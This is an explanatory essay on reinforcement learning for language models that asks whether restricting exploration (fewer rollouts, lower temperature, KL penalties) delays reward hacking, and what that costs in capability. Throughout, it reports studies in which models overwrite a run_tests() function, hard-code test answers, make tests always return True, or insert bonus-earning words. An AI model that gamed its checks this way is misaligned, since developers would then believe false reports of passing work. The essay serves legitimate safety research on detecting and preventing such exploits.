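# The capability cost of limiting exploration as a defence against reward hacking

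## How one search process finds both solutions and exploits

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers apply it to language models that have already learned to predict text, mostly to improve reasoning, programming and tool use. The model being trained is called the *policy* because, mathematically, it is a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. A *rollout* is one sampled response, or one full attempt at a task that takes many steps. The program or model that scores rollouts is the *verifier*, and training with one is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR.

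A verifier usually checks less than its designers care about, so a model can sometimes earn high reward without doing the intended task. Such behaviour is called a *reward hack*, or *exploit*. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built a simple example from programming puzzles. Their prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the answer. If the model's answer defines a function with that name, the new definition replaces the real tests and the answer passes. Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, learned to do this during training without being told that it could. Some of its replacement tests contained only a return statement. Others printed the test values without checking them, or checked for the same wrong output that the model's own solution produced.

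Because training of this kind can only reinforce what the policy samples, one possible defence is to restrict the sampling so that exploits turn up late or never. This is common practical advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks a penalty for drifting away from the starting model first among defences against reward hacking, ahead of better reward models and early stopping. But good solutions come from the same sampling, so restricting it can suppress them too.

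### One training step

A common training algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. One step on a coding task goes like this. The policy samples a group of responses to the same problem. The verifier runs each one and returns a reward. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each individual reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

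advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The *advantage* is how much better a rollout did than its group. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response receives the same advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

In a toy group of eight rollouts, passing the tests earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0. Two rollouts pass by solving the problem, one passes by overwriting the tests, and five fail. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48.

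| Rollouts | What the code does | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Solves the problem | 1 | +1.29 |
| 1 | Overwrites the tests | 1 | +1.29 |
| 5 | Fails the tests | 0 | −0.77 |

The exploit gets the same advantage as each real solution, and changing the size of the reward makes no difference. Wong and colleagues give a reward of 3.0 for passing and 0.5 for code that compiles, but if all eight programs compile, the advantages stay the same because normalisation removes the scale. Training may even favour the exploit slightly. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each response, so each token of a short response carries more weight, and a fake test function with an unfinished solution may well be short.

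*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as compression, in which an evaluator maps many different behaviours to the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore score the same, and optimisation then drifts towards whichever behaviour with that score is easiest to produce.

The same arithmetic shows why hard problems are dangerous. If nobody in the group solves the task and one rollout exploits it, the mean falls to 0.125 and the exploit's advantage rises to about 2.65, twice what it was alongside two honest solutions. If all eight rollouts exploit the task, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no learning signal. *DAPO* (2025), a widely copied open training recipe, filters out such groups as waste. But when a policy has settled on cheating, the missing signal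 also means that the reward no longer pushes it back towards solving the problem.

Much smaller experiments are consistent with this. For *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2 1B on short writing tasks with a secret bonus for using an arbitrary word such as "silver". According to the company, the model learns the hack only if it already uses the word sometimes, the bonus varies between rollouts, and the legitimate task does not dominate the learning signal. The bonus dominated learning when the model had already mastered the legitimate task or could not do it.

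### What "exploration" means here

*Exploration* is the range of behaviour the policy samples during training. Three separate controls determine this range, and papers that report an effect of "exploration" usually vary only one.

Drawing fewer rollouts per training step makes a rare exploit less likely to appear, but it also makes a rare good idea less likely to appear. Wong and colleagues drew 256 rollouts per step, 16 for each of 16 prompts. If an exploit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in any rollout, a step of that size has a 23% chance of containing it at least once. *DAPO* drew 8,192 rollouts per step, 16 for each of 512 prompts, so the same exploit would appear about eight times in an average step.

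The simplest way to control how randomly a model samples is *temperature*, a number that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before it picks each token. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, halving the temperature cuts the unlikely one to about 1.2%. This reduction compounds when an exploit needs several unlikely tokens in a row. Another way is an *entropy bonus*, a term in the training objective that rewards the policy for keeping its choices spread out. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys both, and also counts curricula, tree search and rewards for novelty as exploration. These other methods change which problems or branches the policy encounters, so they raise somewhat different questions.

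The *clipping range* also affects exploration, though less directly. GRPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set ratio, typically 20%, from its value when the policy generated the rollouts. *DAPO* points out that this barely restrains a token at 90%, whose ceiling of 108% is above the maximum possible probability, while a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Unlikely behaviour therefore becomes more common only slowly. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% for that reason, and the policy's samples became more varied. Clipping only has an effect when the algorithm makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so the limit had no effect because no token's probability had changed yet.

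Many runs limit how far the policy moves by penalising its distance from a *reference model*, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities the two models give to the policy's own responses. A coefficient β sets the weight of this *KL penalty*. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. *DAPO* dropped the penalty, arguing that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point.

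A finding about one control may not apply to another, because they act at different stages of training. At the first training step, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the KL penalty does nothing to stop it from sampling an exploit. The penalty only limits how common the exploit can become afterwards. Using fewer rollouts or a lower temperature does roughly the opposite. It makes the first encounter less likely, but once the policy cheats in half of its responses, eight rollouts will include a cheat about as reliably as sixty-four.

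Whole runs also can't be ranked by how much they explore, because the order depends on the measure. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of policies trained against judge models, drew 8 rollouts for each of 32 prompts, clipped at 20% and 28%, and used no KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 rollouts per question and used a KL penalty. The 2026 run was therefore more restrained in the number of rollouts per prompt, but freer because it had no KL penalty.

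Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that if a system draws n responses from a fixed model and keeps the best-scoring one, n limits how far its behaviour can move from the model's. The KL divergence cannot exceed log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.2 for eight draws. Training has no such cap, since each update starts from where the last one ended. Wahi also shows that distance alone does not rank methods by how vulnerable they are, because the verifier can be accurate for behaviour far from the original model's, while a small change can make a nearby exploit much more likely.

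Raising an exploit from 0.1% of responses to 90%, while keeping the relative proportions of all other responses the same, produces a KL divergence of about 5.9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends adjusting β to hold the divergence near 6. If that target refers to whole responses and is measured in natural logarithms, a policy could meet it while using the exploit in 90% of its responses.

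Reward hacking is different from *exploration hacking*, which Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) define in *Exploration Hacking* as a model strategically altering its own exploration to influence how training changes it.

### Measuring what the defence costs

The defence should preserve *clean accuracy*, the share of tasks the model solves as intended, without an exploit. Measuring this takes some care because a model that has learned to overwrite tests will also do so during evaluation. Wong and colleagues therefore rename the evaluation function when they test their trained models, choosing from eleven other names, so that a model gains nothing by defining run_tests().

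The *capability cost* of a defence is the clean accuracy lost by using it, and its size depends on which run the defended model is compared with. One possible baseline is an undefended run on the same tasks with the loophole open. The other is full training on those tasks with the loophole closed. Wong and colleagues report both, along with results for the untrained model.

Comparing a defence with an undefended run makes the defence look better than it is, because once the undefended model discovers the exploit, it learns to cheat and its ability to solve the problems stalls or declines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts at 12% clean accuracy, reaches 25% when trained with the loophole closed, and drops to 10% when it trains undefended and learns to hack. A run with limited exploration that ends at 18% is eight points better than the undefended run but seven points worse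 than the run with the loophole closed. Even cancelling the training would count as an improvement over the undefended run, because the model scored 12% before the run.

One defence in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments was a penalty from a judge model. Qwen3-4B trained under this penalty finished slightly above its untrained level and far below the run with the loophole closed. A comparison with only the hacked run would have missed most of the lost learning. Capability cost should therefore be measured against full training with the loophole closed.

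That baseline is available only when experimenters know the loophole and can remove it, as they can in a purpose-built test environment but often can't in a commercial training run. Comparing a restrained run with it also lumps together two losses, since the run can fall short because it explored too little to find good solutions or because it found the exploit anyway. Repeating the restrained run with the loophole closed would separate the two.

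### The case for restraint as an argument

With these terms fixed, the case for limiting exploration comes down to four premises:

1. Less exploration means later exploits.
2. Exploits arise through exploration during training, and not by other routes.
3. The reasoning gains lost to restraint are tolerable.
4. No targeted measure protects as well for less.

Anecdotal evidence supports the link between search and exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Klissarov and colleagues in the computer game NetHack, where an agent learned to take hallucinogens so that it would appear to have reached its goal. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick in the same environment, and the experimenters suspected that their method found it because it searched deeper. But the method had also changed what the agent was rewarded for, so the effect of search cannot be isolated.

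Even if limiting exploration delays exploits, the delay only helps if training ends first or somebody uses the extra time. In Prime Intellect's experiments, rarer words took longer to spread, but their rarity didn't stop them from spreading. A word that initially appeared in 1.56% of stories reached half of them after 18 steps. "Tuesday", which initially appeared in 0.16%, had reached 47.7% after 100 steps and was still rising.

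The apparent length of the delay also depends on how *hack onset* is defined. *SimHack* (2026), which predicts onset before a run begins, defines it as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. "Tuesday" climbed only to 47.7%, so it had no onset by that definition. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* requires only a rise of five percentage points over the starting rate, sustained across two consecutive evaluations, and "Tuesday" rose far more than that.

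The second premise can fail before reinforcement learning starts. The model's training text may have described cheating on tests, or the worked answers it was trained to copy during supervised fine-tuning may have included examples of it. Limiting exploration would then keep the policy close to a starting point that already contains the exploit. A fair test has to measure hacking at each stage, as *Countdown-Code* (2026) does for models as released, after fine-tuning and after RLVR.

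Whether the loss of reasoning ability from limiting exploration is acceptable depends partly on what the model is for, but the size of the loss is an empirical question, and there is reason to expect it to be more than trivial. *DAPO* attributes the poor results of its first run partly to entropy collapse, in which the policy's choices narrow until its rollouts are nearly alike.

The last premise is consistent with the results of Wong and colleagues, who intervened during training and found no method that fully removed reward hacking without some effect on performance. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) seems to contradict it. That study tested finished models on tasks with tools and found that hardening the environment, mainly by protecting the evaluation and limiting access to files, cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with no measurable loss of task success. But those models were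 no longer learning, and a policy in training gets thousands more chances to find whatever the hardening missed.

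## Does less exploration delay the discovery of exploits?

Limiting exploration can delay exploits, but probably by less than the first premise suggests. Before an exploit dominates a run, the policy must first sample it (*discovery*), and training must then make it common (*amplification*). Fewer rollouts and a lower temperature mainly slow discovery. In the experiments that allow a comparison, amplification took longer than discovery.

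### The arithmetic of discovery

If each rollout has a probability p of containing the exploit, then n independent rollouts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

and the first one arrives after 1/p rollouts on average. For an exploit with p = 0.00001, or one in 100,000, the formula gives:

| Rollouts per step | Average steps to first exploit | Chance of one within 100 steps | Chance of one within 400 steps |
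|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 1,560 | 6% | 23% |
| 256 | about 390 | 23% | 64% |
| 1,024 | about 98 | 64% | 98% |

Cutting the number of rollouts per step from 1,024 to 256 makes the policy take four times as many steps on average to discover the exploit, but it still needs an average of 100,000 attempts. If the developer then trains for four times as many steps to make up for the lost experience, the policy is as likely to discover the exploit during training as it was before the cut.

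Temperature, unlike the number of rollouts, changes p itself. Suppose an exploit depends on three tokens that each have a 10% chance, with one likely alternative each time. The full sequence then appears once in 1,000 rollouts, or about every fourth step at 256 rollouts per step. At half the temperature, each token has a chance of about 1.2%, and the sequence appears once in about 550,000 rollouts, or 2,150 steps. Lowering the temperature can therefore delay discovery much more than reducing the number of rollouts. It equally delays the discovery of any correct solution that depends on three such unlikely tokens.

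### Amplification takes longer

Prime Intellect's experiments with secretly rewarded words let readers compare the two stages, because the company published how often the model used each word before training. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, trained for 100 steps with a batch size of 128. In one series the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The third column below is calculated from the baseline rate; the company measured the other figures.

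| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Expected steps to first appearance | Steps until half the stories use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 4.9 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2.5 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 1.7 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | first step | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | first step | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | first step | 0 |

"Tuesday" should have first appeared within about five steps, but after 100 steps it was in slightly less than half of the stories. Nearly all of the delay was therefore amplification, the time the word took to become common after it first appeared. The baseline rates are rough because all six match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, so the rate for "Tuesday" may be based on a single story. But even if the true rate were five times lower, the word should have appeared by about step 25.

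Prime Intellect interprets its results differently and says that an early "search" phase dominates when the baseline is below 1%. That is reasonable if "search" includes the long period when "Tuesday" appears only occasionally. At a rate of 0.16%, fewer than one step in five contains a "Tuesday", so most updates don't reinforce it. The policy has to sample the exploit many times before it is common enough to be reinforced at every step. The number of rollouts therefore still matters for a while after the exploit first appears.

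Rarity may not be the only reason "Tuesday" was slow. The company chose words that ranged from natural to unnatural in a forest story, and "Tuesday" required a different kind of story. As "Tuesday" spread, "iron" became 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points, while fairy-tale words such as "crystal" declined. "Copper" fitted in easily as a copper key or a copper-coloured leaf and changed almost nothing else.

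A study of judge models gives a better idea of how much reinforcement a takeover needs. For *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, researchers took Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and used fine-tuning to plant tricks that fool a judge, such as answering a mathematics problem with only "{" or "Thought process:". They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. Before training, they calculated each trick's *exposure*:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses using the trick × share of those the judge accepts

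If 2% of 256 responses use a trick and the judge accepts 60% of those, the trick's exposure is about three rewarded responses per step. In all 12 of the main runs where a trick took hold, the trick with the highest exposure took hold first. By then the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for it, far more than one lucky sample would provide.

The onset step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so a trick with twice the exposure took hold in about half the steps. In the main runs, no trick with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. Before the tricks were planted, only 19 of 174,760 responses used any of them, which corresponds to an exposure below 0.03 even if a judge accepted every one. Three control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation. The fitted formula would put onset at around step 11,000, which is far outside the tested range. A low starting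 rate can therefore protect a run of ordinary length without making the exploit impossible.

Once an exploit is established, it helps itself grow. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive how the ratio of exploits to correct answers changes in an idealised version of training that always follows the exact average gradient:

growth rate of log(exploits / correct answers) = a(1 − a) × (L + hD)

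Here a is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts, and h is the share of accepted responses that are exploits. D measures how differently the model's parameters must change to favour exploits rather than correct answers. D is never negative, so the term hD pushes towards more exploits, and the push strengthens as h rises. L is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits. If L is negative enough, exploits decline.

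In this idealised training, an exploit with any probability above zero affects the average gradient from the start, so there is no discovery stage. Drawing fewer rollouts only makes the estimate of that gradient noisier. The noise can delay the point at which the exploit becomes dominant, but it does not change which behaviour the verifier rewards more.

The last stage of amplification is fast. In Prime Intellect's runs with the word "silver", use of the word stayed near zero, then climbed to about half of all responses in roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeover. This timing is partly automatic, because the variance of a yes-or-no reward is always largest when half the responses earn it.

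### Later in steps, or later in samples?

*SimHack* is the largest direct test of rollout numbers, with 325 runs and more than 19.3 million rollouts. It trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. In most runs, the loophole was that the model could overwrite the run_tests() function. In 20 runs, the prompt showed example tests whose answers the model could hard-code. The standard setting was 16 prompts per step with 16 rollouts each, and other runs used up to 64 rollouts per prompt.

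With the same starting policy, more rollouts per prompt led to an earlier onset of hacking, which supports the first premise. The experimenters say this also confirms what many researchers already suspected. But hacking became dominant even though the runs already restrained exploration somewhat by sampling at a temperature of 0.7, dropping the least likely tokens and using a small KL penalty.

*SimHack* counts onset in training steps, and a step with 64 rollouts per prompt uses four times as many samples as a step with 16. To hack earlier *per sample*, the larger run would have to reach onset in less than a quarter of the steps. It usually won't, judging by how GRPO weights rollouts. If one exploit is the only success in a group of G rollouts, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. The update then averages over the group, so the exploit's weight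 is 3.9/16, or 0.24, in the small group and 7.9/64, or 0.12, in the large one. A rare exploit is about four times as likely to appear in the large group, so its expected contribution to each update roughly doubles, while the number of samples quadruples.

By this estimate, onset comes after fewer steps but more samples when groups are larger. The estimate leaves out the optimiser's rescaling of updates, and it applies only while exploits are rare and the group contains no honest solutions. The results of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* suggest instead that, if a takeover needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded exploits, it should need about the same number of samples whatever the group size. But all of the paper's runs drew 256 responses per step, so they didn't test this. Neither line of reasoning implies that smaller groups delay onset when it is measured in samples.

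The policy learns its honest skills from the same samples, and larger groups also gave higher accuracy in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025). If fewer rollouts slow honest learning as much as they slow hacking, the model starts to hack later but has learned no more by then, so the developer gains little.

Older evidence from outside language models is weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, compared five algorithms on games, navigation and simulated robots. In episodes labelled by experts, A3C hacked most often, at 26.4%, and SAC least often, at 17.8%. They attribute A3C's rate to aggressive exploration. But SAC's objective includes an entropy bonus, so it is an odd example of low exploration, and the two algorithms differ in many other ways.

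### The starting rate does not settle the onset

*SimHack* found that policies with a higher initial hacking rate often did not reach onset sooner. Some took much longer, while others that rarely hacked at first picked up the exploit quickly. If discovery were the main obstacle, the policies that already hacked more often should have reached onset first.

That doesn't necessarily contradict the success of exposure as a predictor, because the two studies measured different things. Exposure ranks tricks that compete within one run, and it counts only responses that the judge accepts. *SimHack* compares different policies, and its hacking rate includes attempts that earn no reward and correct solutions that come with weakened tests. In its hard-coding runs, programs that were simply incorrect but happened to pass the examples were fairly common at the start. Clear hard-coding was much rarer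 at that point, but hard-coding still took over.

Onset also varies by chance from run to run. The experimenters ran each of eight training recipes ten times on the larger model. When they used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of the other five, the error averaged 24%. Their simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, had an average error of 11%. A single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence about whether fewer rollouts delayed onset, unless the difference is large. Prime Intellect's table has only one figure per word, so the one-step gap between "copper" and "ocean" is probably due to chance.

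### Other ways to move the onset

Several changes that do not alter exploration greatly shift when reward hacking begins. Prime Intellect varied the difficulty of the legitimate task while secretly rewarding the word "silver". The task was to write a short text, for example on the benefits of exercise, that met up to nine requirements, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas.

| How the legitimate task was scored | Legitimate score during training | Steps until "silver" reached 50% |
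|---|---|---|
| Must meet every requirement | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest requirement | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must meet any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The slowest takeover took twice as long as the fastest. When the legitimate score is stuck at the bottom or top of its range, it hardly differs between rollouts, so nearly all the difference in their reward comes from the secret bonus.

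Two attempts to steer the model away from "silver" backfired. In the first, the company added a rule against using the letter "v", which would exclude "silver". Hacking increased, apparently because the rule also excluded many ordinary words and so limited the legitimate score. In the second, the company used a system prompt to tell the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. Hacking began to rise sharply at step 41 with this instruction and at step 64 without it. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the steps were 53 and 66. The company suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely. An instruction meant to narrow what the policy samples can therefore make the exploit easier to find.

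The judge-model experiments also suggest that difficulty matters. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tricks took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of the runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted the tricks equally often in both sets, but honest successes were scarce on the hard problems, so an accepted trick received about 2.6 times the advantage it did on the easy ones.

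Wong and colleagues found that easier coding problems slowed hacking, made it less common overall and protected the gains in performance. To check whether hacking was only delayed, they trained the same runs for another 400 steps beyond their usual 400. The average hacking rate and performance did not change, so in that setting easier problems lowered the final hacking rate as well as delaying hacking.

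In *SimHack*, the common practice of training on easy problems before hard ones led to earlier reward hacking than many other orderings did. *SimHack* suggests that this may be because the hard problems are concentrated late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with an exploit that the policy has already found.

They then used their simulator to compare many orderings of the same problems and tried four promising ones in real training. The onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Clean accuracy before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms, which would turn 20% into about 21%. This gain is small, but the new orderings delayed hacking without reducing exploration, whereas fewer rollouts or a lower temperature would be expected to reduce accuracy.

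The amount of training data also matters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that hacking developed faster when training used a random 20% of the problems. It suggests that a judge's weaknesses are much the same for every question, while mathematical skill depends more on the problem. A policy can therefore learn to fool the judge from fewer examples than it needs to learn the mathematics.

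### Some exploits come along with good answers

The discovery formula assumes that p stays constant until the first exploit, but ordinary learning can raise or lower it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using judge models that score open-ended answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. They added a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as certain words or self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and healthcare questions.

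For the first 60 steps, before any hacking, they used an odds ratio to measure whether successful answers contained the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. A ratio of 1 means no connection, and 0.5 means the odds of finding the feature were half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones.

| Feature with a bonus | Questions | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Healthcare | 1.02 | 68 |
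| Certain words | Healthcare | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Healthcare | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Exploits that occurred about as often in good answers as in bad ones took hold early. Self-praise was more common in worse answers, so learning the task discouraged it, and it began around 400 steps later than the blessing phrases. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, but the same pattern appeared when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. Two more combinations, blessing phrases in the instruction task and fixed formats in the healthcare task, produced no hacking. The researchers think those features were too rare for the policy to find in the time available.

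How fast an exploit spread after onset seemed to depend on how reliably the model could produce the exploited feature. In most runs, the exploit's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The fixed format spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked for that format, the model produced it in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

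The early onsets are a problem for a developer who wants to limit exploration, because a policy that samples cautiously can still easily find an exploit that often appears in good answers. Limiting exploration is better suited to exploits that are rare and unrelated to the task, but policies are already slow to find these.

### Estimating how rare an exploit is

A developer who knew in advance the probability p that a rollout contains an exploit could work out how much restraint a run needs, but measuring a very small p takes many samples. If n rollouts contain no exploit, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/n. Showing that an exploit is rarer than one in 100,000 rollouts therefore takes about 300,000 clean rollouts, while a training run of 400 steps with 256 rollouts per step draws only 102,400.

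*Which Loopholes Get Found?* needed only 4,000 samples per starting policy and set of problems because it was looking for exploits common enough to take over within 300 steps. Rarer exploits, which are the ones that matter in a long run, would not show up in a test of that size. Searching for an exploit by hand doesn't solve the problem either, because, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding one failure doesn't establish how probable it is.

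*Importance sampling* is a standard shortcut for estimating how often a model cheats. Researchers sample from a modified version that cheats more often, then weight each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. The method fails when the modified model rarely produces the kind of cheating that the original would be most likely to produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It can make the estimate collapse even when the modified model cheats all the time.

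The research group EleutherAI ran into this problem when it tried to detect exploits early. It fine-tuned the open model GPT-OSS-20b on coding problems with deliberately weak graders, using worked examples of exploits instead of reinforcement learning so that the exploit rate would rise predictably. To estimate that rate, the group trained a copy of the model to write exploits and had the copy produce the reasoning that leads up to them. The original model then continued from the first words of that reasoning.

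At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of 3 in a billion. Direct counting, based on only two exploits, gave about 3 in 10,000. With 256 rollouts per step, the estimated rate implies a first exploit after more than a million steps, while the counted rate implies one at about step 13. At checkpoint 15, the estimates were still too low by a factor of almost 100,000. They became roughly accurate only when exploits were common enough to count directly.

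The method failed because it looked for deliberate cheating, and most of the early exploits seemed accidental. The reasoning behind 35 of the 56 exploits at checkpoint 15 contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model was reasoning normally and happened to write code that fooled the grader.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Within the first few checkpoints, it correctly separated the exploit types that later exceeded a 10% rate from those that did not. However, this was an easy test with 16 cases, and it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. EleutherAI has not yet shown that the trend is predictive within a single reinforcement learning run.

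*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, without a modified copy. It repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event. The method was more efficient than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, but it still needs a definition of the event, so a developer can use it only for exploits that somebody has already thought of.

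### What a delay is worth

If reward hacking starts later, the model has more time to learn without it, and the broader misbehaviour that can follow from it is also delayed. But unless training ends before the hacking starts, the developer still has to notice it and either stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint.

The reward curve will not show when a model has started exploiting the verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training against a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, raised that judge's scores sharply, while scores from a panel of reference judges improved much less and then levelled off. More generally, Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier accepts both correct answers and exploits, the full record of prompts, responses and rewards looks statistically the same whether or not some of the accepted answers are wrong. Early stopping therefore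 requires information about correctness from elsewhere, such as hidden tests or human audits.

A capable model can provide some of it. Wang and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs and asked it to find when hacking began, without telling it about the planted bias. Its answers were off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the format exploit, which spread slowly. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the agent also used its own standard for a good answer. But the agent compared early responses with late ones, so this method is better suited to choosing a checkpoint to return to than to giving a timely warning.

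Timing is difficult even with a good detector. A team that evaluates its model every 25 steps could miss an entire 20-step climb like the one in Prime Intellect's "silver" runs. Hacking can also rise quickly from a low rate. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a probe for signs that a model has learned what its flawed reward favours. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but scored high on this probe reached an average hacking rate of 37% 20 steps later, compared with 25% for checkpoints that started at 15% to 30% but scored low.

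Developers can also use the extra time to fix the verifier, though one fix may not last long. In two runs, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* blocked the trick that had taken over and trained again from the same starting point. In one run, another trick took over only 10 steps later than the first had, and in the other, 20 steps later. These policies had 14 planted tricks available, so an ordinary model might take longer to find a replacement.

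Delay alone does not permanently prevent reward hacking. The easy problems used by Wong and colleagues lowered the final hacking rate by changing how much reward the policy could get without hacking. But drawing fewer rollouts leaves the exploit just as rewarding as before, and a longer run makes up for the missed attempts.

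## Exploits that limited exploration does not prevent

Limiting exploration can only delay exploits that the policy has not yet found. The second premise, that exploits arise through exploration during training, is false if the model can already cheat when reinforcement learning starts. It would also be false if narrow search itself caused cheating, by making the policy settle on an exploit before it had sampled anything better. There is good evidence that models can cheat from the start, but much weaker evidence that narrow search causes cheating.

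### Cheating learned from worked examples

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked answers from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* tests what happens when a few of those answers contain cheating. The model must solve an arithmetic puzzle by combining a set of numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It earns reward when the test passes. The experimenters separately check the arithmetic against the original puzzle, so they know which passes are fake.

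OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the worked answers. When it could not find a solution, it sometimes cheated, for example by making the test always return True. The experimenters followed common practice and kept every answer that passed the test. About 1.2% of the 15,599 answers they kept were cheats.

Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. With it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B went from almost no cheating to peaks of 80% to 90%. When the experimenters removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles legitimately. The exploration settings hadn't changed, so the difference came from the fine-tuning data.

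The policy still had to sample the cheat before training could reinforce it, but this is easy for a model that has seen examples. If a model reproduced the cheats as often as they occurred in its data, 54% of steps with 64 rollouts would contain at least one cheat. Cutting a run from 256 rollouts per step to 64 would then delay discovery by about one step.

Lowering the sampling temperature suppresses an exploit while it is rare, but can make it more common once it has become the model's usual response. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 85.0% of its responses at temperature 1 and in 96.3% at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token.

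The examples also affected how the models cheated. The fine-tuned 7B model almost always overwrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without seeing any examples, instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

Fine-tuning on the cheats did not teach every model to hack. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero, and Llama-3.2-3B's stayed below 20%. But the share of cheats in the data matters. In a further experiment with 2,000 worked answers, Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% whether 5%, 10% or 20% of the answers were cheats. The 5% version contained only 100 cheats, fewer than the original data, but they made up a larger share of the training data.

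This result probably holds for other coding tasks. The experimenters tested the trained models on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and showed them some of the tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The models cheated by hard-coding the answers to the tests they were shown, a different trick from the one they had used on the puzzles.

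Mathematics is less exposed to reward hacking because, as *Countdown-Code* points out, checking a final answer against a known correct one leaves almost no natural loophole. Cheating examples should matter more when a judge model or a rubric scores the mathematics.

### Knowing an exploit without using it

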